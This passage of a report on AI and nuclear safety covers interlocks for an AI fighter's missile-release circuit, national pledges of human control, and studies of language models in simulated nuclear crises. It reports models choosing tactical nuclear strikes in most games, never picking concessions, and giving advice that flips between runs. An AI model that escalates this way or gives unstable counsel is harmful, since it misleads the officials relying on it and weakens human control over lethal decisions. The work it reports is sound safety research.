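The extra officer reduces the missed errors only from 80 per cent to 71.

Reviewers also work in layers. The Department of Energy designs and builds the weapons, the Department of Defense holds them for most of their lives, and both must judge their safety. For any work on a weapon, the Department of Energy requires two independent measures to interrupt each credible route to an accidental detonation, in case one fails. Like Britain's Ministry of Defence, it ranks procedures below engineered protection. Study groups check the measures, a separate safety chief oversees the groups, and contractors may refuse work they consider unsafe. An under secretary must approve any work that lacks the second measure.

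A programme for autonomous weapons could adopt this rule without new technology. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons sets no minimum number of independent barriers.

### The example aircraft's release circuit

The four principles also suit the missile-release circuit on the example aircraft, because a missile needs electrical power to launch and designers can control how that power reaches it.

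| Principle | Nuclear weapon | Example aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A barrier keeps stray power from the detonation parts | The AI's computer has no electrical path to the launcher except through two switches |
| Incompatibility | The strong link needs a unique signal | The first switch needs a code from the commander, which the aircraft does not store |
| Inoperability | The weak link melts early | A timer cuts power to the launcher when the authorisation expires, and a fuse fails early in a fire |
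| Independence | A second strong link has a different signal | The second switch has its own navigation unit and works only inside the permitted area |

The aircraft needs some changes because it faces an enemy. An enemy can record a signal and send it again, unlike lightning, so each code must work only once. If two navigation units both rely on GPS, they aren't independent, because an enemy who fakes GPS signals can mislead both. The enemy can also jam the code, which keeps the missile safe but leaves the fighter unprotected.

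With these changes, engineers could make a strong argument that the AI can't fire without authorisation, whatever command its network outputs. Suppose they reduce the chance of an unauthorised release to one in a million missions. In the safety case, the estimated rate of commander-approved attacks on the wrong object was one in 10,000 missions, and possibly eight in 10,000. Even at the lower rate, these attacks would account for 99 per cent of the remaining risk.

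More switches would not reduce that risk. The strong links in a nuclear weapon check that a person intended to arm it and that it has flown as expected, but not whether the target is right. If the example aircraft chose its own targets, its recogniser would have to determine whether each one was right. Engineers can measure the temperature at which a weak link fails, but they have no equivalent measurement for the recogniser because they can't list the pictures that would make it fail.

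### Promises of human control

AI can also affect nuclear war from outside the weapon, by sorting warning data or advising leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

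| State | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Presidents' meeting, November 2024 |
| United States, Britain and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions | Joint working paper, August 2022 |
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases", for both informing and executing the president's decisions | National report, May 2026 |
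| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | National report, 2026 |
| China | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | White paper, November 2025 |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 |
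| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Statement to the UN |

These are political commitments, not treaties. The United States also has a legal provision, section 1638 of its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which declares a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This is weaker than a ban because it is a statement of policy and uses the word "should". The quoted words also cover only carrying out the president's decision. A president who relied entirely on an AI's summary would satisfy them, as long as people carried out the order.

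The US–China statement has a similar gap, because it covers the decision but not the advice behind it. The American, British and French wording is broader because it includes "informing", but it does not specify how much an AI may filter before a person sees the data. If software reduces 1,000 sensor readings to three and an officer studies those, a human is in the loop, but the software has chosen what she sees.

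The Arms Control Association reports that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not negotiating any. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, describes two proposals from September 2026 that would go further. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that the United States and China let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a shared definition of human control, so that the two governments can't use the same words for different levels of automation. Neither government had endorsed the proposals at the time.

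The broader outlook for arms control is poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreement on AI may nevertheless be easier to reach than agreement on other nuclear questions.

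### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders may take advice from AI, what the AI would recommend matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew that this was an accident.

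In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefield targets. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. After one side took a nuclear step, such as a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

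GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who tried only open-ended games would have called it restrained. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The set-up also encouraged aggression. It rewarded territory and gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, and some players were told that their opportunity might not return.

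Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of games. They put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times with the answers in random order. This produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose restraint, or choose to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2 per cent of responses, but the models chose to threaten it in 8 to 22 per cent.

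Much of the apparent conflict with Payne's 95 per cent comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the benchmark, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

$$1 - 0.981^{31} \approx 0.45.$$

Deadlines, accidents and an opponent who hits back may account for much of the rest.

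For anyone considering AI advice, the benchmark's most useful result is that the models' answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might produce the opposite advice. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

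Neither experiment included people facing the same choices, so neither can show whether the models are more warlike than human leaders. Jensen and colleagues cite two other studies, both from 2024. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could respond more aggressively. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in games between invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. All these models are now behind the best available, and newer ones may behave differently. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested what happens when a model advises a person who makes the final choice, which is how a government would most likely use one.

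### Would AI make nuclear warning safer?

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* asks whether better data and decision support reduce nuclear risk or make escalation faster and harder to follow. The hopeful argument is that AI could quickly compare radar, satellite and other data, recognise a faulty sensor and spare leaders a false alarm. But the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". It quotes a warning from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that combining data with AI "may create false confidence" in the information leaders use, which is a form of automation bias.

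Both effects can occur together. Let $f$ be the number of false alarms that reach leaders each year, and $q$ the chance that they launch a nuclear attack because of one. The expected number of mistaken launches a year is then roughly

$$f \times q.$$

Suppose AI reduces false alarms from ten a year to one. If $q$, the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch, stays at one in 100,000, the risk of a mistaken launch falls tenfold. But if leaders come to trust the quieter system more and $q$ rises to one in 5,000, the risk is double what it was before the AI was introduced. Better warning reduces the risk only if $q$ rises by a smaller factor than false alarms fall.

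Leaders would have little reason for so much trust. If a real attack came once in 200 years, the improved system would still raise 200 false alarms for each real one, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. Governments publish little about their warning systems, so outsiders can't tell whether AI has reduced false alarms or how leaders have responded.

The principle of independence would help here too. One officer could read the original radar and satellite data without seeing the AI's conclusion, and report separately. Her report would be a check on the AI's reasoning, but not on a sensor fault that had misled them both.
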